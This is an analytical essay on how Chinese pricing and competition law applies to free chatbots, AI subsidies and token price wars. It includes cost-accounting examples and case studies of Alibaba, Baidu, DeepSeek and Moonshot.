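Intent to drive out rivals is difficult to prove. Any company that wins customers with a low price takes some of them from its rivals, so the rivals' losses do not show that intent. Officials would need better evidence, such as an internal plan to raise prices once a competitor had closed.

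The fines are also a weak deterrent for a large company. Officials can confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine of up to five times that amount, but a firm that sells at a loss may have no gains. In that case, the State Council's penalty rules limit the fine to 1 million yuan. Alibaba may have spent that much on vouchers about every two minutes in the first nine hours of its tea offer. In serious cases, officials can also suspend the business.

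### Dominance

The Anti-Monopoly Law carries far larger fines and does not require intent to exclude anyone, but its ban on below-cost selling applies only to dominant firms. The law presumes that a company with at least half of the market is dominant, though the company can try to rebut this.

Among Chinese chatbots, Doubao comes closest to dominance. In May 2026, more than three in four users of AI apps used it. ByteDance could reply that many of them also used Qwen or DeepSeek and could leave Doubao at any time. SAMR's antitrust guidelines for platforms, released around the time of the February talk, mention active users and time spent as measures of market share, and also how easily users can switch or use several services at once. No authority appears to have found a chatbot company dominant.

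Article 11 of the guidelines covers below-cost selling. Officials mainly consider whether a dominant platform is using the price to push out competing platforms, and whether it could profit unfairly after they leave. In the guidelines' example, a dominant platform lets merchants join free and pays them large subsidies for much longer than normal business practice would justify, then sharply raises its fees once competing platforms have left the market.

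Officials can also consider how costs in one part of a platform's business relate to those in another. For instance, a food-delivery app might charge restaurants a commission and diners nothing. If officials looked only at the diners' side, every order would seem to be below cost.

A dominant platform can defend a below-cost price if it has a good reason. Article 16 allows this for promotions, the launch of a new product and the development of another business on the platform, provided the low price lasts only a reasonable time. Copying a competing platform is generally not a good reason. This rule is stricter than the car pricing guidelines, under which a carmaker that discounts only because its rivals do lacks the forbidden intention.

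The guidelines are not binding (Article 37), so SAMR cannot fine a platform for ignoring them. It would have to prove a breach of the Anti-Monopoly Law itself. But SAMR wrote the guidelines and enforces that law, so they are a good indication of how it would argue a case.

### Force

Article 14 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits a platform from forcing merchants, openly or in disguise, to sell below cost under its pricing rules in a way that disrupts competition. The ban applies even if the platform is not dominant and does not want to drive anyone out of the market. The article does not stop a platform from paying for a discount itself.

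In its enforcement notice of 25 March 2026, SAMR describes how a platform might force a restaurant to join a promotion, such as red envelopes or discounts. The platform might push the restaurant down the search results, withhold its payments or remove its dishes until it joins. SAMR also tells officials in the notice to consider the type of product, the scale of production, sales, efficiency, technology and quality before deciding that a price is unlawful.

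The braised pork meal described earlier, which earned the restaurant less than two-thirds of its cost, illustrates the problem. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition, Beijing's regulator found that some platforms had merchants sign agreements letting the platforms run their shops, which allowed the platforms to change prices and add promotions without asking. A platform would call the signature consent, but officials could use the words "in disguise" to disagree.

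SAMR's notice lists platforms, solar panels, lithium batteries and electric cars as priorities in the campaign against involution. It mentions artificial intelligence only in a passage on data rights, as an emerging industry that deserves more protection.

### The platform pricing rules and free services

The state planning agency, SAMR and the internet regulator issued the platform pricing rules on 9 December 2025, four months before they took effect, so the companies at the February talk could already read them. According to Allen & Gledhill, the rules repeat the Price Law's ban on selling below cost to drive out competitors and the ban on forcing merchants to do so. They make exceptions for stock clearance and for justified discounts on services.

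The rules treat subsidies as pricing conduct. They also apply by analogy to businesses that sell through their own websites, so they probably cover a chatbot that only answers questions and a company that sells tokens through an API, even though neither is obviously a "platform".

A platform is also exempt from the below-cost ban if its business model is genuinely to provide a service free over the long term, and if this promotes innovation and improves the long-term welfare of businesses and consumers. Without this exemption, a free map or search engine would always fail the cost part of the test, because a price of zero is below any positive cost. Its owner would then have to rely on officials accepting its motives.

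The requirement that the service be free over the long term makes sense as a check for predatory pricing, because a company that never charges users cannot recover its early losses from them. But it may still recover those losses from others, for example by charging merchants higher commissions once they have no other way to reach those users.

The guidelines' example treats an unusually long free period as a sign of abuse, while the pricing rules treat long-term free service as a reason for leniency. The two are consistent only if the deciding factor is how the free period ends. Officials looking at a chatbot that has been free for six months cannot yet know how the period will end, and Allen & Gledhill mention no minimum period.

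The innovation condition is no easier to apply. A free chatbot reaches people who would not pay for one, and their questions can help the company improve it. But a free chatbot also makes it harder for a start-up to sell subscriptions and use the income for research. Officials would have to weigh the innovation a free service could promote at the company offering it against the innovation it could reduce elsewhere.

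### The Price Law amendment

The Price Law amendment drafted in 2025 does not appear to have passed by early December 2026. The planning agency and SAMR published the draft for comment on 24 July 2025. The draft was meant partly to curb price wars (Changhao 2025, *Translation*). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) listed the Price Law among the bills due for a first reading in 2026.

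In July 2026 a SAMR official said the agency wanted clearer criteria for low-price dumping, stronger enforcement tools and better rules on liability, Economic Information Daily reported. The State Council approved the draft in principle on 16 October and decided to send it to the legislature, according to Yicai. Economic Daily still called it a draft on 11 November.

SAMR also plans a separate regulation against dumping and wants industry associations to write standards for estimating costs, as Yicai reported in September. Until these measures are in place, officials have to apply the 1997 test to AI without an agreed way to calculate the cost of producing a token.

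### Which costs count

There are at least three reasonable ways to count the cost of a token. The narrowest includes only running costs, mainly electricity. A broader one adds the wear on chips and other equipment. A third, total cost, also includes a share of research, training and staff.

Suppose a company charges 2.50 yuan per million tokens (all figures here are invented). For each million tokens, it spends 0.50 yuan on electricity and other running costs, 1.50 yuan on wear to its own chips, and 3 yuan on research and training. A competitor with the same model rents its chips by the hour and pays 2.80 yuan per million tokens, including electricity.

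| Costs counted, in yuan per million tokens | Company that owns its chips | Company that rents its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| Running costs and equipment | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Total, with research and training | 5.00 | 5.80 |

The company that owns its chips is selling above cost on the first two measures and below cost on the third. The company that rents its chips is selling below cost on all three, because rent is one of its running costs. If officials looked only at average variable cost, the measure usually applied in antitrust cases, they could object to the renter's price but not the owner's, even though both charge the same price for the same thing.

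The argument for counting only running costs is that a sale above them helps pay for chips and research. A company with idle machines therefore gains from such a sale even if it is not trying to drive out rivals. But it cannot price this way indefinitely, because chips wear out, and a company that charges just enough to pay for electricity will not be able to replace them.

Total cost is closer to what an AI company needs to earn to survive. It also takes account of a start-up's complaint that a rich competitor can spend billions on a model and then price it as if the research had been free. But the research cost per token depends on how many tokens the company sells. If the company in the example spent 3 billion yuan on research and sold 1,000 trillion tokens, the research would cost 3 yuan per million. If the low price increased sales tenfold, the research would cost only 0.30 yuan per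 million, and the total cost would fall from 5 yuan to 2.30, below the price of 2.50 yuan.

Officials could not know this when the company set its price. They would have to judge whether its sales forecast was reasonable, and companies launching a new model tend to be optimistic.

In September 2026 the planning agency and SAMR partly settled this question for manufacturers with a notice that sets out a unified method for identifying illegal dumping, according to Yu's *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (2026). Officials should in principle use a company's own cost for the product, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). If they cannot calculate that cost, they may refer to the industry average and allow a margin below it.

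The notice covers industrial products, not AI services, and the industry average cost would be a risky benchmark for AI. If the average company spends 4 yuan per million tokens and an unusually efficient one spends 1 yuan, the efficient company could charge 2 yuan, double its cost, and still appear to be dumping. Economic Daily wrote in November that regulators should examine the cost structure behind a price, and that price cuts that result from better technology are a sign of a lively market. The commentary appeared soon after the State Council approved the amendment and presumably reflects official thinking, but it is not law.

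No authority appears to have ruled on any of the four cases below, so the legal conclusions are analysis.

### Tea for 0.01 yuan

During Alibaba's New Year campaign, a customer could order a milk tea through Qwen for 0.01 yuan, and Alibaba paid the rest with a voucher, which would be 17.99 yuan for a tea that normally cost 18 yuan. As long as the shop received its usual share of the 18 yuan, it did not sell below cost. The main legal difference from the braised pork meal is that the restaurant bore the loss on that meal.

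A shop might have had a complaint if Alibaba had made it take part and pay for some of the discount. The law on forced low prices does not cover the sudden rush of customers that left some shops short of staff.

It is less obvious how to apply the Price Law, because Alibaba was not selling the tea. In economic terms, it was paying people to use Qwen, which made Qwen's price negative. That is below cost by any measure, so the case would depend on what Alibaba intended. It clearly hoped to take users from Doubao, but that is ordinary competition. The vouchers lasted less than a month, and Alibaba could hardly have expected to drive ByteDance out of business in that time.

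An antitrust complaint could instead start from Alibaba's strength in online retail, where SAMR fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its dominance. A competitor might argue that Alibaba was using profits from that market to subsidize its entry into another. The guidelines mention cross-subsidies as a possible means of abuse, but they accept short promotions and new product launches as justifications, and Alibaba could claim both. The free-service exemption would not help Alibaba, because the pricing rules were not yet in force and a voucher is not a long-term free service. On the available facts, though, it probably did not need an exemption.

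### Baidu's free chatbot

Baidu has offered Ernie free to the public since April 2025, while still charging businesses. Every answer costs money to produce, so Baidu is supplying Ernie below cost if officials consider only the public users. The free-service exemption has applied since 10 April 2026, and Baidu has a fairly good claim to it. By December 2026 Ernie had been free for 20 months, and nothing suggested the offer was temporary.

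The word "genuinely" could still be hard to apply. Ernie may help Baidu attract people to its search engine, where it can sell advertising. But if that disqualified a service, most free internet services would be disqualified, because they make money from something else. A more suspicious case would be a company that advertised its chatbot as free and later charged people to retrieve their saved work.

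Even without the exemption, it would be hard to show that Baidu intended to drive out its competitors. In Morgan Stanley's data, the separate Ernie app had less than 1% as many daily users as Doubao. Baidu would have had to outlast ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which could also afford to give their chatbots away. It was more likely trying to keep its existing users. Baidu is not dominant in chatbots either, though a complainant might try to base a case on its position in search.

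The exemption probably does not cover the 500 million yuan in red envelopes that Baidu handed out over the New Year, because giving people money to use a service goes further than not charging them for it. Baidu would have to defend the red envelopes as a promotion, as Alibaba would have to defend its tea.

If Baidu began charging for Ernie again, that alone would not make the free years unlawful. Their legality would depend mainly on whether users still had other chatbots to choose from, because a price rise is much less worrying when users can switch to an alternative such as Qwen.

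### DeepSeek's margin

DeepSeek's token price cuts are the best known, but its margin figures suggest that it charges well above the cost of serving its customers. It aims to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and the equipment lasts about five years.

Suppose DeepSeek buys equipment for 600 million yuan. To recover that in ten months, it needs to take in 60 million yuan a month. Spread over 60 months, the cost is 10 million yuan a month. If there were no other costs, DeepSeek would keep 50 million of every 60 million yuan, a gross margin of about 83%.

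DeepSeek's reported gross margin for January to July 2026 was 82.9%. It is a little surprising that this is so close to the calculated margin, because the calculation leaves out electricity. If electricity and other running costs came to 5 million yuan a month, and DeepSeek still wanted 60 million after paying them, its revenue would be 65 million and its margin about 77%. The ten-month target may therefore refer to revenue before running costs, or DeepSeek may have done better than its target.

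Either way, the reported margin does not fit the claim that DeepSeek's price is close to its electricity cost. At a margin of 82.9%, the company spends 17.10 yuan serving customers for every 100 yuan it takes in. Even if all of that went to electricity, its average price would be almost six times its electricity cost. Chips account for some of the spending, so the true multiple must be higher.

The claim could still be right about DeepSeek's cheapest product, cached input in quiet hours. But nobody buys cached input alone, so it would make little sense to judge its price separately. For the programming job described earlier, with 90% of the input cached, the customer would pay about 0.02 yuan for the cached text and 0.12 yuan for the output, plus a charge for the rest of the input.

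DeepSeek also cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, so its prices were higher for most of the period behind the 82.9% figure. A cautious estimate assumes that the figure describes V4-Pro before the cut and that costs did not change afterwards. Tokens that used to sell for 100 yuan would then sell for 25 yuan and still cost 17.10 yuan to provide, leaving DeepSeek 7.90 yuan, a margin of about 32%. That is much lower, but the price would still exceed running and equipment costs.

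Gross margin leaves out most spending on research and training, so a high margin does not rule out selling below total cost. At a margin of 82.9%, DeepSeek would be selling below total cost only if research, training and other overheads came to more than 4.8 times the cost of serving customers, which is possible for a company that develops its own models. The margin may also leave out the cost of running DeepSeek's free chatbot.

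SAMR could therefore find that DeepSeek priced below cost only if it defined cost broadly. It would still have to prove that DeepSeek wanted to exclude rivals, or that it was dominant. Neither looks likely, because DeepSeek's customers can switch to Alibaba, ByteDance or Zhipu, and it raised its prices at busy times in August. On the available figures, DeepSeek's prices are probably lawful.

### What Kimi K3 costs to run

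Kimi K3's cost is harder to calculate. It can be estimated roughly from the price of running the model on rented machines. Eight chips at $8.99 an hour each cost $71.92 an hour. If they can process about 4.06 million input tokens and produce as many output tokens in that hour, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost about $17.70.

Moonshot AI charges 100 yuan for a million K3 output tokens, or about $14.90 at September's exchange rate. That is less than the estimated rental cost of $17.70, but customers also pay for input. Moonshot would cover the full cost if it earned at least $2.80, or about 19 yuan, from each million input tokens. On this calculation, K3's price is near its rental cost, and a small change in the assumptions could put it above or below.

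Those assumptions are not very reliable. The cost would fall to $8.85 if the machine processed twice as many tokens in an hour, and rise to $35.40 if it processed half as many.

The estimate also assumes that customers buy equal amounts of input and output, but a programming assistant may use fifty input tokens for every output token. Much of that input may come from the cache, which reduces both Moonshot's costs and the price it can charge.

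Rent is a particularly poor measure of what it costs a company to use its own chips. It includes the rental company's profit, and it rises when chips are scarce, even though the chips already in use have not become more expensive. If a rental company charges enough to recover the price of a chip in 20 months, and the chip lasts 60, the rent is three times the chip's depreciation. An owner's cost would then be $5.90 plus electricity, rather than $17.70.

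But if Moonshot does rent its chips, officials would be right to count the rent as a cost. They would need the company's contracts and usage records, not an hourly price from a website. They would also have to decide how to treat the cost of the research behind K3, which the estimate leaves out.

Moonshot would have a good defense even if its price turned out to be slightly below cost. It raised its prices sharply with K3, and a company trying to drive competitors out of the market would be unlikely to do that.

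## The case for rational competition, premise by premise

Most free and cheap AI in China appears to be lawful, so the case for discouraging it has to be economic. Officials have made that case mainly about food delivery and online shopping, and parts of it do not apply to chatbots and tokens.

### What officials want instead

The Party journal Qiushi published a commentary on platforms in its 1 June 2026 issue. The commentator wanted companies such as Alibaba, Meituan and Pinduoduo's owner PDD to end their price wars and invest more in AI and cloud computing, according to The Next Web's *China just told its tech giants to stop fighting on price*, which describes a draft. Sinocism's *Qiushi 2026 Issue 11* (2026) shows that the same issue carried a speech by Xi Jinping on future industries. The editors called platforms a "carrier" for new quality productive forces, the Party's name for growth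 driven by technology.

Qiushi presented AI as the better use of the money, less than four months after a talk that many people took as a warning about AI spending. The two positions are compatible if building models and data centres counts as investing in AI and giving away milk tea counts as a price war. The commentator probably meant this, but a company that pays for tea is also paying to find users for its model. DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent in the same week, and no official appears to have objected.

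SAMR was more specific on 20 September. Its deputy head, Shu Wei, promised cost investigations and price inspections of companies that take the lead in "malicious" low-price competition and disrupt business, according to the news site Ifeng. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) applies "take the lead" to the authorities instead, which obscures who is at risk. In the Chinese version, a company that starts a round of discounts is at greater risk than one that follows.

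DeepSeek started the 2024 token price war and was among the first to cut prices in May 2026, so it would be an obvious candidate for such an investigation if its prices counted as malicious. Neither account of the briefing defines "malicious". Shu also reported 29,000 cases by the end of August in a campaign against goods that are both cheap and shoddy, but selling a good model at a low price is a different problem.

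In the most recent statement in Qiushi, on 1 December, Yang Dong used food delivery as the example of involution and listed deepfakes and false information as the new problems that AI brings. This does not settle whether competition in AI also counts as involution.

### Why Beijing might prefer research to discounts

In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zhang and Song reconstruct the reasoning behind the campaign and then reject it. They write that for about a decade Beijing supported price competition because cheap goods and easily available work helped people on low incomes. It now puts innovation first, partly because of the trade war with the United States.

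Supporters of rational competition argue that Chinese companies often copy one another because patents do not cover many business ideas and protect even advanced technology poorly. A company that develops something new soon faces rivals selling much the same thing for less. If it could keep its margin, it could spend the money on research and sell something its rivals do not have. Supporters therefore think 100 billion yuan does more good when innovative companies keep it than when consumers save it through lower prices.

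Zhang and Song infer much of this, noting that government documents do not spell out the logic. They also say it is unclear what innovation Beijing hopes for in food delivery, and suggest drones and robots as possibilities.

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Spending on subsidies and low prices wins no lasting advantage.
2. It takes money from research.
3. It harms merchants, workers or quality.
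4. It feeds deflation.
5. A regulator can curb it without weakening useful competition.

Officials do not need to show all of these harms, but they must be able to reduce whichever one they rely on without doing more damage than the price war did.

### Whether the spending wins a lasting advantage

Food delivery provides the best evidence that it does not. The newsletter Tech Buzz China calls the platforms' spending the largest marketing spend on a single category in the history of China's consumer internet, and concludes that it produced no winner. The digest of Caixin's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025) describes platforms spending heavily to secure users they already had, in a market where people can easily use several apps.

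JD.com may have gained from the food-delivery price war. In the fourth quarter of 2025, less than a year after it entered, it had 19% of the market, against 48% for Meituan and 33% for Ele.me, according to iResearch estimates that Zhang and Song quote. JD.com was still subsidising orders at the time, so the share may not last. The lack of a winner also means that customers can choose among three large services, none of which dominates.

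Economists have a standard account of when it pays to subsidize customers early. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's 2007 survey of markets with switching costs and network effects describes a pattern of bargains followed by high prices. Suppose two companies can each serve a user at a cost of 10 yuan a year, and the user would switch companies only to save more than 6 yuan. In the second year, the company that has the user can charge up to 16 yuan without losing them. To win that future profit of 6 yuan, both companies are willing to charge as little as 4 yuan in the first year. The user pays 20 yuan over the two years, exactly what the service costs to provide.

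In this example, the early loss is neither wasteful nor predatory. But if the user can switch companies without expense or effort, the second-year price stays at 10 yuan and the company never recovers its discount. Yuanbao lost most of its holiday users, which suggests that chatbots are closer to this second case, though shopping assistants may be an exception.

The subsidies may still have had value that no single company could keep. Bai Chen, a social security scholar at Renmin University, distinguishes subsidies that open up a new market from those that fight over an existing one, and puts recent food delivery subsidies in the second group. AI companies still had many new users to attract. By Yang's figures, 602 million of China's 1.125 billion internet users used generative AI at the end of 2025, which left about 523 million potential newcomers. If one of them tried Qwen because of Alibaba's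 tea and later settled on Doubao, Alibaba lost its money but China gained an AI user. A company that considers only its own profit will spend too little on attracting newcomers and too much on taking users from rivals.

For token prices, the premise is mostly true but matters less. Developers can often switch suppliers with a small software change and some testing, so a discount wins customers only while it lasts. That is a problem for a seller that charges less than its costs, but a seller whose price covers its costs has no early loss to recover.

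Easy switching also weakens the fear of predatory pricing, because it makes recoupment (recovering the losses later) harder. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for others to run, so a seller that raised its prices would soon face companies offering a comparable model for less. SiliconFlow, a start-up that sells access to models, raised 2 billion yuan and increased its revenue tenfold within a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba and Tech Peers Pivot Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2026). New companies could evidently still enter this business during the price war.

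Not all competition lawyers share this confidence. Wang and Gu warn of a spiral in which involution leads to monopoly, which then makes involution worse, and Zhu Gonghuan wants antitrust standards on predatory pricing adapted to platforms. Their concern is reasonable where a platform controls access to customers. But officials cannot easily argue that subsidies in a market win no lasting advantage and also that they will create a monopoly there.

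### Whether it takes money from research

Lin Lili made the official argument in People's Daily in July 2026 that platforms spend large amounts of resources on price contests, which leaves less for quality and technology. Bai Chong'en, dean of Tsinghua University's business school, adds that a price war reduces the incentive to innovate. A company that earned little from its last invention has less reason to pay for another.

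As a rough test, the table compares the New Year AI budgets with figures from the companies' accounts for the last full financial year before the delivery war.

| Billions of yuan | Alibaba (year to March 2025) | Tencent (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 57 | 71 |
| Capital spending | 86 | 77 |
| Sales and marketing | 144 | 36 |
| New Year AI giveaway, 2026 | 3 | 1 |

Alibaba's giveaway came to about 5% of a year's research spending, and Tencent's to about 1.4%. As shares of research and capital spending combined, which includes data centres, they were roughly 2% and 0.7%. Even if Alibaba spent 5 billion yuan, Morgan Stanley's higher estimate, it could still have paid for research.

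Food delivery is different, because the three groups' marketing costs rose by 156.8 billion yuan, nearly three times Alibaba's research budget in the table. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba's net income fell 19% to 102.1 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. The AI giveaway's announced budget equals an eighth of that drop of about 24 billion yuan. Alibaba still earns enough to afford more research if it wants to do it.

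In the year shown, Alibaba spent two and a half times as much on sales and marketing as on research, so there is no strong reason to expect it to put most of any extra profit into research. If the end of a price war moved 100 billion yuan from customers to companies, and the companies spent a tenth of it on research, customers would have paid 100 billion yuan for 10 billion yuan of research. The government could fund the same amount of research directly for far less.

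Token prices matter more to research than red envelopes do, because a start-up such as DeepSeek or Zhipu has few other sources of income. By the cautious estimate of DeepSeek's margin given earlier, the company kept 82.90 yuan from tokens that sold for 100 yuan before the 75% cut, and 7.90 yuan from the same tokens afterward. It would have to sell about ten and a half times as many tokens to have as much money left for research.

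That may be achievable. China's token use almost quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, and at that rate it would grow 10.5-fold in about ten months. But DeepSeek would need enough chips to serve those customers, and its higher prices at busy times suggest that it was short of them.

Price pressure can also lead to research, since a seller has to become more efficient to charge less without losing money. NTU's *The Institutional Rivalry Underlying Divergent AI Paths in China and the US* (2026), citing The Economist, attributes Chinese companies' competitive results, achieved with much smaller investments, to cost efficiency, open-source development and wide application.

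Zhang and Song compare Beijing's thinking to the "inverted U" that Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in British data in 2005, in which innovation rises as competition becomes tougher, then falls. Companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of one another, but a company far behind may give up if fierce competition would leave it little profit even after it caught up. Beijing presumably thinks that many Chinese industries are past the peak. But Jiang's analysts saw the gaps in ability among Chinese model makers narrowing. By that theory, tougher competition should encourage research more than discourage it, at least for companies that can stay in business.

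### Whether it harms merchants, workers or quality

Here the evidence from food delivery is strong. In the best-known example, a restaurant kept 1.25 yuan, or 7% of the menu price, from an 18-yuan portion of dumplings. People's Daily Overseas Edition does not break down the other 16.75 yuan into discounts, delivery and fees. The promotion terms that Beijing's regulator published are more informative. When a restaurant gave up 6 yuan and the platform added the minimum of 1 yuan, the restaurant paid for 86% of the diner's discount.

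The newspaper also cites a survey, without saying who conducted it, in which profits had fallen at eight in ten restaurants since the delivery war began and nearly four in ten had been forced to switch to cheaper ingredients. SAMR recorded 505,000 complaints and reports about food delivery in 2025, up 14.1%, and almost 52% of them concerned food safety. But people also ordered far more meals. Meituan's daily orders rose by a quarter in a single week in July, so complaints per order may have fallen.

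The strongest objection comes from Zhang and Song, who write that diners, riders and restaurants all benefited from the subsidies. They may be right about the total gains but overlook how unevenly those gains were shared. Bai Chen says that subsidies tended to favour leading companies and well-known brands, and that weaker merchants had to join a competition they were poorly equipped for. Riders earned more for a while. Yu Ling, a competition lawyer, argues that powerful buyers pass competitive pressure down the supply chain, and that antitrust law focuses too little on them.

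Workers' problems also have more direct remedies than a limit on discounts. In August 2026, Beijing's authorities got Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD.com to try a "red light stops the clock" rule, which gives riders extra delivery time for waiting at traffic lights. Platforms can follow this rule whatever they charge for a meal. A commentary on Qiushi's website welcomed the rule and called for platforms to compete on service and not only on speed and cost.

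Little of this applies to the chatbot giveaways. Alibaba funded its tea vouchers itself, so the shops did not have the dumpling seller's problem, although their staff and the riders had some miserable shifts. The cash prizes from Tencent and ByteDance involved no merchants. That would change if Alibaba began charging shops for a place in Qwen's recommendations and made them pay for the next round of vouchers.

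Small businesses buy tokens, so low prices mostly help them. The pressure falls on other model makers. The closest equivalent to using cheaper ingredients would be running a cut-down model under the original's name. Customers would find it hard to notice at first that the answers were shorter or worse. CAICT's measurements of speed and capacity are averages, so they reveal little about quality at the bottom of the market.

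### Whether it feeds deflation

Bai Chong'en explains how a price war could weaken the whole economy. Employees of companies that lose money become anxious and spend less, banks and other lenders may suffer losses, and local tax revenue falls. State media made a similar argument about restaurants when they blamed the delivery war for holding back the recovery in consumption.

In an interview published by Peking University's PKU BiMBA, the economist Huang Yiping gives another reason why platforms might worsen deflation. Low prices used to stay local, but an online platform can spread them across the country. But Huang also says that supply has long exceeded demand in many industries, which leaves companies little choice but to cut prices. If so, platforms amplify deflation without being its main cause, and stopping their discounts would leave the excess supply in place.

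The AI giveaways were too small to matter. Morgan Stanley estimated them at 8 billion yuan, or about 7 yuan per internet user, paid once. They probably increased demand, since Alibaba was paying people to visit tea shops that would otherwise have had normal sales. Making a chatbot free can lower measured prices once, but keeping it free does not lower them again the following year.

Spending on tokens is also a small part of the economy. Chinese businesses were expected to use about 22 trillion tokens a day through public clouds in early 2026. Even if they all paid CAICT's average list price of 13.46 yuan per million, which many do not, the bill would be about 300 million yuan a day, or 108 billion a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of China's roughly 140 trillion yuan economy. Token use has grown quickly since, but it would have to grow many times over before token prices could have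 much effect on the general price level.

Price cuts that come from more efficient models are also welcome, because they don't require anyone's wages to fall and customers can spend the savings elsewhere. The deflation premise is the weakest of the five when applied to AI, for both gifts and tokens.

### Whether a regulator can curb it safely

Officials and scholars close to the campaign say they do not oppose competition. MLex's *China distinguishes legitimate discounting from 'malicious' low-price conduct* (2026) describes a commentary in a publication linked to SAMR. According to the commentary, the campaign targets low quality at low prices, and reasonable discounts can benefit consumers. Fan Liangcong, a commercial law scholar, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that the aim was to guide "rational competition" and end abnormally low prices without taking bargains away from consumers.

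That distinction is sensible, but Fan also explains why it is hard to enforce. Online transactions are too numerous, fast-changing and opaque for officials to monitor properly, and they involve business methods that officials do not yet understand. This description fits AI well, because only the seller knows what a token costs it, and that cost can change when a new version of the software comes out.

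Regulation may also change the form of the spending without reducing the amount. Tech Buzz China says regulators curbed the most visible kind of food-delivery subsidy, but the spending moved elsewhere. A ban on red envelopes for chatbot users could easily lead companies to buy more advertising or sponsor more televised galas. Zhang and Song raise a worse possibility, that companies could keep cutting prices by spending less on innovation, which the regulator wanted to protect.

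Customers would lose something too. A user who gets free tea would lose little, but a small business that pays for tokens every day would notice a price floor. In the carmaker example, the extra profit from ending the discounts comes entirely from buyers. Unless the companies use that money to make better cars, "rational competition" has the same result as a cartel.

Zhang and Song think several industries have understood this. Makers of electric cars, solar glass and cement, as well as the delivery platforms, welcomed a campaign meant to discipline them because it might tolerate collusion. Some of these companies may just have wanted to stop losing money. Still, SAMR's plan to have industry associations write cost standards deserves suspicion. An efficient seller might hesitate to charge less than the association's figure even if its own cost was lower, and all its rivals would know that,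 so the figure could keep prices up without any agreement between them. The platform pricing rules ban price collusion as well as dumping, but officials would find it awkward to prosecute companies for staying above a figure their own policy had produced.

Newcomers have the most to lose from a ban on heavy discounts. A new company usually has to give people a reason to try an unfamiliar product, and a low price is the simplest one. JD.com relied on low prices in food delivery, as did DeepSeek in the token market. An established company can live with a ban much more easily because it already has the customers.

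Yang offers a partial answer in Qiushi by proposing heavier duties for platforms with more users and influence, while leaving small platforms and start-ups room to grow. This would have protected DeepSeek in 2024, but it would have helped JD.com, a retail giant new to food delivery, only if officials had looked at its position in each market separately. The proposal could also stop the largest companies from matching a start-up's price cut, even though such matching spreads the benefit to most customers.

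SAMR could reduce these risks by targeting conduct that is harmful whatever the price. It could require platforms to pay for the discounts they advertise as their own, which would have helped the dumpling seller. For tokens, it could act against sellers that overstate how much text they processed or substitute a weaker model. Such rules fit the official complaint about low quality at low prices, and regulators could enforce them without calculating the true cost of a token. Wang and Gu similarly want regulators to separate reasonable competition from malicious involution to avoid excessive intervention.

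The premise about regulation is plausible for user subsidies under rules of that kind. A temporary cap on cash gifts by the largest platforms would probably also do little harm, but it would achieve little. The premise is doubtful for token prices, because a general price floor would protect inefficient sellers and penalise customers, and a case-by-case inquiry into "malicious" prices would depend on cost figures that companies have a strong incentive to manipulate.

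### The conflict with "AI Plus"

The government has its own reason to want cheap AI, because low prices will help it reach its adoption targets sooner. Under the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, it wants companies, schools, hospitals and public offices to adopt the technology quickly. It aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

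A column in Taipei Times (2025) had already pointed out that AI seemed to be following the food-delivery wars, which forced out smaller companies and cut the price of bubble tea to 1.68 yuan, while the government was counting on AI to lift large parts of the economy. Officials therefore have to worry about prices that are too high and prices that are too low. If tokens are expensive, a small factory may not bother with AI. If sellers lose money on every token, some will close or raise their prices suddenly, and the factory will have built its systems around a service it can no longer rely on.

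The second danger is real but smaller than in many industries, because customers can switch suppliers and published models remain available after their developer fails. The factory would face some disruption and perhaps a higher bill. This is a better reason to choose a supplier carefully, and perhaps keep a backup, than to make all suppliers charge more today.

A consistent policy would welcome prices that fall because costs have fallen and discourage prices that depend on losses. But the two look the same to the factory, and often to officials in Beijing as well. Local governments have acted without waiting for a solution. Nanjing's publicly funded token vouchers will have much the same effect as the private subsidies that SAMR has spent two summers trying to restrain.
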